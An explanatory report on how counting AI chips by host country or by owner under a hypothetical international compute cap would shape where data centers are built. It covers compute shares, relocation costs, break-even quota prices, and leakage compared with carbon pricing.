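# How Counting AI Chips by Owner or by Host Country Would Affect Where Data Centers Are Built

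## What it means to count an AI chip to a country

A cap on AI chips is a proposed limit, set by international agreement, on how much AI computing power each country may have. No such cap is in force as of December 2026. To apply one, countries would have to agree on which country each chip counts to, because companies often keep chips outside the country where they are headquartered. Counting chips by location would give firms and governments a reason to put new ones in other countries. If chips were counted by their owner's nationality instead, moving them would not change which country they count to, but changing the owner might. The choice of rule could therefore affect where companies build data centers, the large buildings that house the chips.

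### Chips, data centers and the case for a cap

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), far faster than an ordinary processor can. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) identifies AI chips by their support for the short number formats common in AI work, their circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and memory fast enough to feed those circuits. Nvidia's H100 and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are well-known examples. Developers use these chips to produce a model from data (training) and to run the finished model for its users (inference).

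A single chip can do little of either job at the scale of today's leading models, so companies install many thousands of them together in a data center, with the networking, cooling and power supply they need. The largest system that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, the Colossus machine of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. It needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households.

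Chip models differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough, since a chip that excels at one task may do worse at another, but a cap would need something like it. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power because it relies more on weaker models, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures. A cap on the number of chips would count weak and strong chips equally, which would reward countries for replacing weak chips with strong ones.

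One reason to limit chips, rather than models or data, is that AI progress depends heavily on them. The computing power ("compute") used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues regard that growth as a major cause of improvement in the models' capabilities. Anyone who wants to slow AI development, or to stop one country from getting far ahead, has reason to limit compute. The other reason is practical. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, summarizes the argument that outsiders can observe and measure compute, unlike data or algorithms, and that governments can restrict it because it is physical hardware. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia leads in chip design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC in manufacturing, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

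In this report, a cap is the most AI chips, measured in computing power, that may count to one country under an agreement. Countries bound by the agreement are members, and all others are outside countries. The cap would apply to every member. The closest any government has come to national ceilings was a US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, which capped exports of AI computing power to most countries but set no limit on the United States itself.

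### Owner, operator, host and user

Suppose an American cloud company buys a few thousand chips, installs them in a data center that a Malaysian firm runs near Kuala Lumpur, and rents them to a Japanese developer whose engineers log in from Tokyo. Four parties then have some control over the same chips: the American company as owner, the Malaysian firm as operator, Malaysia as host country, and the Japanese developer as user.

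Under the host rule, a chip counts to the country where it is physically located (Malaysia in this case). Under the owner rule, it counts to the country where its owner or the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters (the United States). A user rule would count it to the country of whoever uses its computing power, including over the internet (Japan). None of these rules depends on who operates the chip, although the operator often has the best records of what the chips are doing. Negotiators could also write a combined rule, meaning any rule based on both host and owner.

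The host and owner rules correspond to two long-established grounds on which states claim legal authority, which Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States and China, for example, have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Several governments can therefore have a valid claim to legal authority over the same data center. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government with such a claim can control the data center depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

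This matters for a cap because a country would have to answer for the chips that count to it. A host government can send inspectors to the building or have its power cut off, while the owner's home government can give orders to the parent company. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think the host is generally in the better position, since enforcing one state's law on computers in another is difficult and other states may contest it. Liu and Turobov (2026) are more cautious. In *AI supply chain country report*, they argue that neither a firm's headquarters nor production on a country's territory alone establishes that the government is in control. They compared the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished systems, on both measures. Switzerland held nine positions through headquarters and one through territory, while Vietnam held one through headquarters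 and four through territory.

The host is the easiest party to identify, because a chip is in only one place at a time. Ownership is harder to determine. An AI company may share ownership of a data center with a property developer or outside investors, often through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one asset. It may also own the chips outright but pledge them as collateral for a loan. Epoch AI assigns such chips to the technology company informally, without strict legal criteria. That is reasonable in research, but an agreement would have to specify which share of ownership determines the country a chip counts toward. The location of a company's headquarters can also be misleading. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. The owner rule refers to the ultimate parent because of cases like this.

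Users are even harder to identify. Microsoft rents some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers, so there may be two or three tenants between the chips' owner and the person running a program. Tenants also change, sometimes by the hour, even when the chips don't move.

One could also count a chip to the country of the company that designed it. A study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, which circulates in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权*, treats the chip vendor's nationality as one level of "compute sovereignty", alongside the data center's location and its owner's nationality. This method would hardly work as a basis for a cap, because nearly every chip would count to the United States. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which they had chip information.

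### Who hosts AI compute and who owns it

The United States is far ahead when chips are counted by location. Pilz and colleagues collected public records of about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of these systems' total performance and China about 15%. That was equivalent to 850,000 H100 chips in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

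Those numbers are small because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputer performance. Coverage also varies by company, with about half of Meta's performance included and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still consider the country shares sound because they could check them against other data. The Chinese share is the least reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data in their own comparison and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

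A newer tally uses an entirely different method and agrees with the earlier one to within a few points on the American share, which is better evidence than either tally alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* pages added estimates from customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. By these estimates, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising, with an estimate of 78% for the first half of 2026 alone.

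Changing the unit counted can reverse the ranking of countries. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the "cloud regions" of six large American and Chinese providers. A cloud region is a cluster of data centers that customers can rent from. China had 27 regions offering AI chips and the United States had 22, but the United States had eight of the world's nine regions offering the H100, then the most powerful chip for training. The count did not measure how many chips each region held.

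Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate starts from chip makers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips that an AI developer rents as the cloud company's, and the data do not record where any chip is located. The data also exclude chips smuggled into China in breach of US export rules. Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all the compute in China.

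The American shares of 75% by location and 71% by ownership are not comparable enough to show that the United States would be credited with slightly less under an owner rule. The 71% covers only five companies, and other American firms, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, also own large numbers of chips. The true American share by owner must therefore be higher, though the data don't show by how much. The location figure is also from March 2025, while the ownership figure is from December. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates growth at about 3.3 times a year. At that pace, the world's stock of compute grew by a factor of almost 2.5 between the two dates, so most of the chips in the ownership figure did not exist when the location figure was taken.

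AI developers also use many chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (the former xAI). OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly half of that total and own very little of what they use. This doesn't affect a count by country when the owner and the user are both American, but it does when a developer rents across a border, as Chinese companies can do by buying cloud services abroad.

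### Data centers outside the United States

The two rules give different results for chips that are in one country but belong to a company from another, and these chips can't be seen in worldwide shares. The study by Richardson and colleagues is the closest look at them so far. The researchers searched for data center projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States, and found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, followed up with ordinary searches, and checked by hand everything that went into the dataset. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Where they could, they recorded each project's operator, meaning the company that either ran the data center or sold cloud services from it.

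US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, so their projects were larger than average by value. Among projects that public reports linked to AI, they operated 27% of the projects and 56% of the value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of the value, most of it inside China. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, but that sum appears to count Chinese companies' data centers in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49%, nearly all of it American.

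The 48% American share is a rough estimate. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, representing 36% of the value, partly because the dataset includes planned data centers that had not yet announced one. These projects are in effect all counted as non-American. Where the operator is known, American firms have about 75% of the value. However, public information on Chinese data centers is scarce, and a fuller record of them would lower the American share. Dollar value is also an imperfect measure of compute, since many of the projects are ordinary data centers with few or no AI chips, and construction costs vary between countries.

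The operator of a data center does not always own the machines in it. The companies that the researchers treated as operators by default include Equinix, whose main business is renting space and power to customers who bring their own machines. An owner rule would count those machines to the customers' home countries. But the large cloud companies, which account for most of the value, mostly own what they run, so the 48% is probably a fair first guess at American ownership abroad.

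Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach by one legal route or the other. They start with a figure from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, that 54% of worldwide capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The total is 76%, or 80% if the 56% figure for AI projects is used instead of 48%. The result depends heavily on the 54% figure, which comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the big cloud and internet companies, whatever they are used for. Replacing it with the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers, and using the figure for AI projects, gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.56, or 89%. By this rough estimate, switching from the host rule to the owner rule would raise the American count from about 75% of the world's AI compute to about 89%.

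For many host countries, the change would be proportionally much larger. In 26 countries, American operators accounted for all the investment value that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator. Such a country might have a sizable count under the host rule but almost none under the owner rule, unless its own firms also own chips.

### An example with four countries

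Real figures are too incomplete to show exactly how the rules work, so an invented example is more useful. Countries A, B and C belong to an agreement, and country N does not. B is an ally of A. The agreement caps A at 100 units of computing power, B at 40 and C at 80. A's firms own 90 units in A, 20 in B and 10 in N. B's firms own 10 in B. C's firms own 60 in C and 20 in N. N's firms own 5 in N.

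| Home country of the owner | In A | In B | In C | In N | Owner count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Host count | 90 | 30 | 60 | 35 | 215 |
| Cap | 100 | 40 | 80 | none | |

Row totals give the counts under the owner rule, and column totals give the counts under the host rule. A has 120 units under the owner rule, 20 over its cap, but 90 under the host rule, 10 below the cap. The chips, their locations, their owners and the work they do are the same under both rules.

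A country's spare allowance is the part of its cap that it has not used. Under the host rule, A and B have 10 units each and C has 20. Under the owner rule, A has none, B has 30, and C is at its limit, so a firm from C could not add any units anywhere without breaking the cap. Under the host rule, the same firm could build up to 20 units at home.

The rules also differ in how many units they leave uncounted. Of the 215 units in existence, the host rule leaves out the 35 in N, even though firms from A and C own 30 of them. The owner rule leaves out only the 5 owned by N's own firms. The three caps add up to 220, and the members' combined count is below that total under either rule (180 by host, 210 by owner). A therefore exceeds its cap under the owner rule because of how the agreement divides the total among the members, not because of the total itself.

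A rule that counts chips by user could give another result. Suppose a developer in C rents 15 of the units that A's firms own in B, and owners use all the rest themselves. The host and owner counts don't change, but counted by user, A has 105 units and C has 95, so both are over their caps.

The quota price is what a firm would pay to have one fewer chip counted against a binding cap. Under the host rule, A's cap does not bind until the 10 spare units are used up, so the price is zero and a company there can build at home as if no agreement existed. After that, the price rises above zero and firms have a reason to consider a site in N, where chips count to no member. Their choice then depends on whether the quota price exceeds the extra cost of building and running the data center abroad. Under the owner rule, A's firms face a positive price from the start, but building in N does not lower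 it.

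## What it costs to build a data center in another country

A firm that builds abroad to stay under a cap usually gives something up, because without the cap it would have picked the site that was worth most to it. It relocates when the saving is larger than the loss:

quota price × chips removed from the count > value at home − value abroad

The quota price is per chip. The chips removed from the count are those that would count toward the firm's home country if the firm built there, but don't if it builds abroad. The two values are the data center's lifetime earnings, after all costs, at the best site the firm could get in each country.

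As in the four-country example, the quota price is zero while the home country has spare allowance, and under the owner rule moving chips abroad doesn't remove them from the count. In either case the left side is zero, so a firm builds abroad only where the foreign site is worth more even without a quota saving. Under the host rule, moving chips to another member takes them out of one country's count and adds them to the other's, so the firm saves only the difference between the two quota prices.

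No one has observed a quota price for AI chips, since no cap exists. The value lost by moving is easier to estimate.

### A model of one data center in ten countries

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of the same 100-megawatt data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published the paper in June 2026. In the model, a large technology company uses its own profits to build on a new site, fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. The model calculates twelve years of rental income minus the cost of construction, chips, power, staff and taxes, adds the site's value at the end, and discounts everything at about 6% a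 year after inflation. The resulting net present value for the United States is about $10 billion.

A 100-megawatt site is no longer large. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. But most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips, so the model's percentages should roughly hold for bigger sites.

Delay matters most. Opening a year late costs the American site $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs it $441 million and losing typical state tax incentives costs it $338 million. Electricity matters less than one might expect because it costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's base case. Differences in wages, land prices and building costs matter little because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

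Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, income that arrives a year later is worth 5.7% less, which is close to the model's loss of about 5.5%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer whose computing power arrives late also trains its next AI model late and may lose customers to rivals. The 5.5% figure leaves out that loss because the model values computing power at its rental rate, so it probably understates what delay costs an AI developer.

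The time from project approval to the first running chips is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average of the time it takes if the data center waits for a grid connection and the time it takes if it runs gas turbines on site until the connection is ready. In the United States, waiting for the grid takes about 30 months and starting with turbines takes about 18.

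The ranking of countries by value closely follows these times. The UAE is first, with a value 3.5% higher than that of the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada come next, followed by India in fifth place, and Germany is last. The ranking is sensitive to build times. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects took nine months less, and would fall to fifth if they took a year longer. India would rise to second if it could build a year faster.

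The UAE's lead doesn't account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of capital cost, the UAE falls 1.7% below the United States. In a longer war, with a one-year delay, 20% higher construction costs and an annual premium of 1%, it falls 7.8% below the United States and ranks sixth.

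*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that even in peacetime a 100-megawatt site would have a similar total cost in the UAE and the United States. Energy is cheaper in the United States, and construction is cheaper in the UAE. The comparison leaves out differences in how long a large site waits for a grid connection, which account for much of the UAE's lead in the Carnegie model, so the two results are compatible. GovAI suggests that American companies' interest in the UAE may come from subsidies, business opportunities or a wish to hedge against delays at home.

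The Carnegie model does not include China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center costs $2.4 billion to construct in China and $4 billion in the United States. Building in China would therefore save $400 million per 100 megawatts, but US export controls leave Chinese sites with less efficient chips.

### How far to trust the model

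Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the model's trends more reliable than any single figure, because much of the relevant information is proprietary. They have moderate to high confidence in their American construction times and moderate to low confidence in the rest. Their estimate for grid-connected projects in India is based mainly on two sites from one company, and the one for the UAE largely on a single project still under construction. The construction times also exclude early planning and land permits. Because the model discounts by whole years, the cost of delay rises unevenly. A six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a full year's delay.

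The model's assumption that a chip earns the same revenue in every country is even weaker. When the researchers checked it against Google's and Amazon's cloud prices, most countries fell within a 10% band, with South Korea 23% higher. A 5% rise in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%, so a price difference well within that band could cancel or double the UAE's lead.

The assumed revenue is also high. The model starts with a rent of $10 per chip-hour, which is close to what customers pay without a contract, but large customers who commit for years pay less. At that rent, a full site earns nearly $24 million per megawatt in its first year. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a typical American AI data center, including the chips, at $8.5 million per megawatt. If revenue were about 11% lower, and value responded to a fall in revenue as strongly as it does to a rise, a year's delay would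 cost about $440 million. That is no more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost, so delay would still matter but would no longer clearly be the largest cost.

### The break-even price per chip

Dividing the loss from moving by the number of chips gives the quota price at which moving breaks even. The break-even figures are this report's own calculations from the Carnegie numbers.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 GB200 chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, need just over 200 megawatts, so 100 megawatts can power roughly 50,000. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives nearly the same ratio, with 50,000 chips on 103 megawatts in the first building. Dividing $543 million by 50,000 chips gives just under $11,000 per chip. If building abroad delayed opening by a year and changed nothing else, a quota price near $11,000 per chip would cover the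 cost of the delay.

| Disadvantage of the foreign site | Value lost (million) | Break-even quota price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 18 months later | $877 | $17,500 |
| Opens a year later | $543 | $10,900 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 | $8,800 |
| Opens six months later | $353 | $7,100 |
| No equivalent of US state tax incentives | $338 | $6,800 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 | $3,400 |
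| Hot climate, so more cooling | $60 | $1,200 |

The number of chips is the main uncertainty. The 103 megawatts at Abilene power only the computing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws about 1.4 times as much at its peak. If the model's 100 megawatts cover the whole facility, they can power only about 35,000 chips, and the break-even for a year's delay rises to nearly $16,000. The model's revenue of nearly $200 million a month, at $10 an hour per chip and 70% use, implies a chip count in between, about 39,000, and a break-even of $14,000.

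A GB200 costs between $33,000 and $42,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, or $44,000 to $49,000 with its share of the server. A year's delay is therefore worth between a quarter and a half of the price of the chip alone, or about two months of its rent at the model's starting price. The proportion may differ for newer chips. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies about $55,000 for each Rubin chip, and a megawatt will power a different number of them. A cap would count computing power rather than chips, and the $11,000 comes to about $4,300 per H100-equivalent.

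The break-even price is a one-time payment for a place that several generations of chips would occupy in turn. If a government charged annually instead, the equivalent fee would be around $1,300 a year for twelve years.

In the ranking, a year's delay drops the United States below Finland, Canada and India, so a site in any of those three must be worth at most $543 million less than an American one. For a site with 50,000 chips, a quota price of at most $11,000 per chip would therefore be enough to make a US firm move there. The break-even price for the UAE is about $3,400 in the short-war scenario and $15,600 in the longer one. Without the war it is below zero, so firms should already prefer the UAE with no cap. Most of them build in the United States, so the model must leave out some costs of going abroad, or the UAE must lack room for more data centers. For Germany, the extra 18 months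 alone would put the break-even price at about $17,500, before its other costs.

Host governments can also offset part of the cost. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues left out of the ranking because it was not yet in effect. For a qualifying 100-megawatt site, it could be worth more than half a billion dollars, about the same as the cost of a one-year delay.

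All of these sums are small next to the value of the data center, which is about $200,000 per chip, so a firm that could not build at home at any price would rather accept several years' delay abroad than give up the project. As long as outside countries have room for more data centers, no firm will pay more for a place under the cap than it would cost to move, which limits how far the quota price can rise under the host rule. Any further tightening of the cap mostly produces leakage.

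### New sites, old sites and replacement chips

These break-even prices apply to unbuilt data centers. Developers usually receive the chips at the end of construction, so a firm can relocate a planned site without moving any hardware.

An existing site is much more expensive to move. The chips can be shipped, but the building, cooling plant and power connection stay behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The first building at Abilene cost about $3.9 billion, so by that ratio the parts that can't move cost $1.2 billion, or $25,000 per chip. A firm that shipped its chips abroad would have to spend a similar sum on a new building there and would lose rent while the chips were in transit. It would also struggle to sell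 the old building, because under a binding host cap another AI company could fill it only by switching off chips elsewhere in the country.

The power connection may be the hardest part to replace. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and some take five. In the United Kingdom, some electricity providers have waited ten years or more to connect new supply to the grid. On-site gas turbines can let a data center open a year or more sooner, although large ones now take two to three years to deliver and their electricity usually costs more than the grid's. A country with plenty of gas and quick permits could therefore host relocated data centers sooner than its grid alone would allow.

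Chips also wear out or become obsolete, typically after three to six years. When a firm replaces them, it decides again where to put about two-thirds of the site's capital, so existing sites would respond to a cap later than new ones. Staying has an advantage because the old building is already paid for. But the firm can build a new one abroad while the old chips are still running, so it loses no income to delay. The quota price needed to move an existing site at replacement is around $25,000 per chip, more than twice the price that would divert a new site with a year's delay.

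### Training, inference and distance from users

Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, because no customer is waiting for each step. Inference can often run far from its users too. Light in an optical fiber covers 2,000 miles in about 16 milliseconds, a delay few chatbot users would notice when the answer takes seconds. According to the events company Informa Connect, OpenAI said at the launch of its Stargate project in Abu Dhabi that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, about half the world's population.

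Firms' choice of sites seems to reflect this. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, found that older cloud data centers were spread out to be near users, whereas new AI sites cluster where there is power, good network connections and favorable policy. More than 90% of the computing capacity they project is in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. They used language models to extract siting factors from company reports, policy documents and press coverage, so those factors partly reflect how companies explain their choices in public. AI data centers have not spread across the world even though they don't need to be near users, because they still need power, connections and policies that only some places offer.

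Some computing has to stay close to its users. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say even a short delay may matter for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation, and they expect such uses to grow. Privacy and data sovereignty laws also require companies to process some data inside the country. Copyright law may rule out some locations for training.

This division of labor makes a move easier. A firm could keep its existing buildings at home for customers who need them nearby and train its models at a new site abroad. It would send data and finished models over the network, without shipping any chips. The larger the share of its computing power that goes to training, the more of its growth it could place abroad.

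### Seizure, theft and political change

Once a firm has spent billions on a data center in another country, that country's government has more leverage over it. The government can raise taxes, demand a local partner or, in the worst case, take over the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this leverage as a reason for countries to want data centers, and compare it to the power of oil exporters. For the owner, it is a cost that the model's ranking doesn't include. A one-in-eighteen chance of losing the whole $10 billion would cost as much, on average, as a year's delay.

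War is a similar risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf then rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5% of the insured sum. Even their long-war scenario assumes a premium of only 1% of capital cost, which may be too low for a firm that wants to insure the whole site.

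Theft of a leading model could cost more than the building is worth, because the thief gets the result of all the computing power that went into the model. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, toured a data center of the Emirati company G42. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, company representatives described its security as typical of American commercial sites, and the researchers found no evidence against this. They doubt whether that standard will be enough against state-backed attackers in either the UAE or the United States. The extra risk abroad therefore comes less from weaker security than from the host state's physical access to the machines. A developer worried about this could keep its most valuable models at home, but training them is otherwise the easiest work to move abroad.

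Political change can also make the home country less attractive. American developers have been able to build quickly partly by choosing friendly states, but that is getting harder. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to succeed. But if local opposition slowed the typical American project by a year, their model finds that a data center in Finland, Canada or India would be worth more than one in the United States, and firms would have a reason to build there even at a quota price of zero.

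## Counting by host country and the pull toward countries outside the agreement

The host rule does not count chips in countries outside the agreement, so firms from a member country can keep adding computing power after their country reaches its cap, as long as they can find sites in those outside countries and buy chips for them.

### From a full cap to a data center abroad

In the four-country example, A's firms have 90 units at home under a cap of 100. If they plan to add 40 more there, the first 10 use up the spare allowance. After that, a firm can add chips only by taking over another firm's place under the cap, so a quota price appears. If firms can trade places, it makes little difference whether A's government auctions them or gives them away, because a firm that uses a free place gives up the money it could have earned by selling it.

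The firms behind the other 30 units now compare the quota price with the cost of building abroad, which is roughly $11,000 per chip if the only disadvantage is a year's delay. Those with the best foreign sites leave first. This example assumes that all the firms that leave choose N, the country outside the agreement, although some might choose A's ally B, which has room for 10 more units.

N then hosts 65 units instead of 35, A hosts exactly 100, and no member has broken the agreement. Yet A's firms own 160 units, up from 120, and the world has 255, as many as it would have had without a cap. A's firms can use the chips in N over the internet, so most of their work goes on as before. A cloud company from N could also buy the chips and rent them to A's firms, much as Chinese developers can already rent chips abroad.

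### The leakage formula

Leakage measures how much of the cap's effect disappears in this way:

leakage = increase in chips outside the agreement ÷ reduction in chips inside it

Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the cap. Climate economists use the same ratio for emissions, as in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* (Branger and Quirion, 2014).

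Suppose that moving is too expensive for some of A's firms, so they build only 24 of the 30 units in N and cancel the other 6. Without the cap, the members would have hosted 220 units and N 35. With it, the members host 190 and N hosts 59:

leakage = (59 − 35) ÷ (220 − 190) = 24 ÷ 30 = 80%

The cap has kept 30 units out of member countries but has lowered the world total by only 6. A comparison of before and after would miss this, because the members' count still rises from 180 to 190. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap, so any leakage figure depends on a forecast.

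Chips can also leak without any firm leaving. If chip makers are already selling all they can produce, the chips that A's firms don't buy go to the next bidder, who may well be in an outside country. Leakage could then approach 100% until the makers cut production. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes a similar effect with fossil fuels, where carbon pricing reduces demand for fuel, which lowers its world price and leads other countries to burn more.

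### What each government stands to gain

A country that stays outside the agreement gains data centers, along with tax revenue and leverage over foreign firms. This gain can grow as other countries join. Suppose four similar outside countries attract 28 units from members, 7 each. If three of them join and reach their own caps, the fourth could attract all 28, plus any units displaced by the caps in the three new members.

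In practice, a lone outside country might run out of power or building sites, and more firms would then have to stay at home or cancel their projects. Similarly, in the 25 climate modeling studies that Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola pooled, forecast carbon leakage was nearly 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions covered by a trading system. Wider membership would probably reduce total leakage, but it would also make staying out more profitable for the last few countries.

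The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, expects firms in outside countries to lobby against joining the agreement because they could make huge profits by pushing ahead. Firms in prospective member countries would lobby too, for fear that less careful rivals abroad would undercut them. The team also points out that the cost of monitoring outsiders would be especially heavy for small countries.

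A's government may not mind if its firms build in N instead. Its count stays within the cap, its developers keep their computing power, and much of the profit still goes to parent companies in A. It does lose construction work, some tax revenue and direct control over the machines, but it may consider these losses minor if it accepted the cap mainly so that C would accept one too. C has the same incentive. Each could object to the other's data centers in N, but neither could point to a breach, because chips in N don't count toward either country's cap under the host rule.

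B's problem is different, because foreign firms take up half its cap. Of its 40 units, A's firms occupy 20 and its own firms 10. If B's firms want 15 more, only 10 fit. B could auction the remaining units to any firm, reserve them for domestic firms, or make foreign owners rent part of their capacity to local users. No government has yet had to ration a cap on chips, so there is no precedent. Reserving units would help B's own AI industry but could send A's firms to N. The EU faced a related choice with carbon and gave free emission allowances to industries it thought likely to leave. If B did the same with chip units, firms would have a reason to threaten to leave.

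### What firms did under carbon pricing

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a useful precedent because it also counts by location. Since 2005 it has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and plants must hand in one allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit. A German steelmaker that moves production to Morocco no longer needs allowances for that production.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola reviewed models of several emissions trading systems and found that the average forecast leakage was 27%. The estimates range from −8% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. A negative figure means that emissions outside the system also fall, for example because cleaner technology spreads.

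Studies of what firms actually did have mostly found less leakage. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola pooled these studies by type and found no significant effect on international trade or on the transfer of emissions within companies, but a significant shift of investment toward places without a carbon price. Each result rests on only three or four studies.

Multinationals should be the quickest to move, since they already have plants elsewhere. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 of them from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which owned plants under the EU ETS. It used the companies' answers to an annual survey of emissions by region to test whether the European share of emissions fell faster in regulated companies than in the others. The share did not fall faster, and the study could rule out leakage above 14%. However,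 the allowance price averaged only about €10 a tonne in those years, and the paper limits its conclusion to modest price differences. Many vulnerable industries also received generous free allowances.

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, reached a different result with another method. They located almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals and used emissions maps to estimate CO2 emissions around each one between 2010 and 2019. Emissions around the African subsidiaries were about 2% higher where the parent company's European operations faced a carbon price one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger in countries with weaker environmental rules. The companies also invested less in Europe but no less worldwide, which suggests that they moved some operations. However, the maps can't separate a subsidiary's emissions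 from those of its neighbors, and a 2% rise in Africa is not a leakage rate. If African sites are a small part of these companies' emissions, the finding is compatible with the 14% ceiling.

Allowance prices have since risen from about €6 in 2016 to €25 by the end of 2018, and then quadrupled again after further reforms. In *Climate regulation, firm emissions, and green takeovers*, De Jonghe, Mulier and colleagues used data on 2,207 regulated firms from 2013 to 2023 to compare firms that had high emissions for their revenue with low-emission firms in the same industries. After 2017, the high-emission firms cut emissions by about 13% relative to the others, with no relative loss of revenue. They also didn't shift their acquisitions to companies outside the system. This is the best evidence that a high carbon price need not drive firms away, but the acquisition data would not show whether a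 company had built a new plant abroad.

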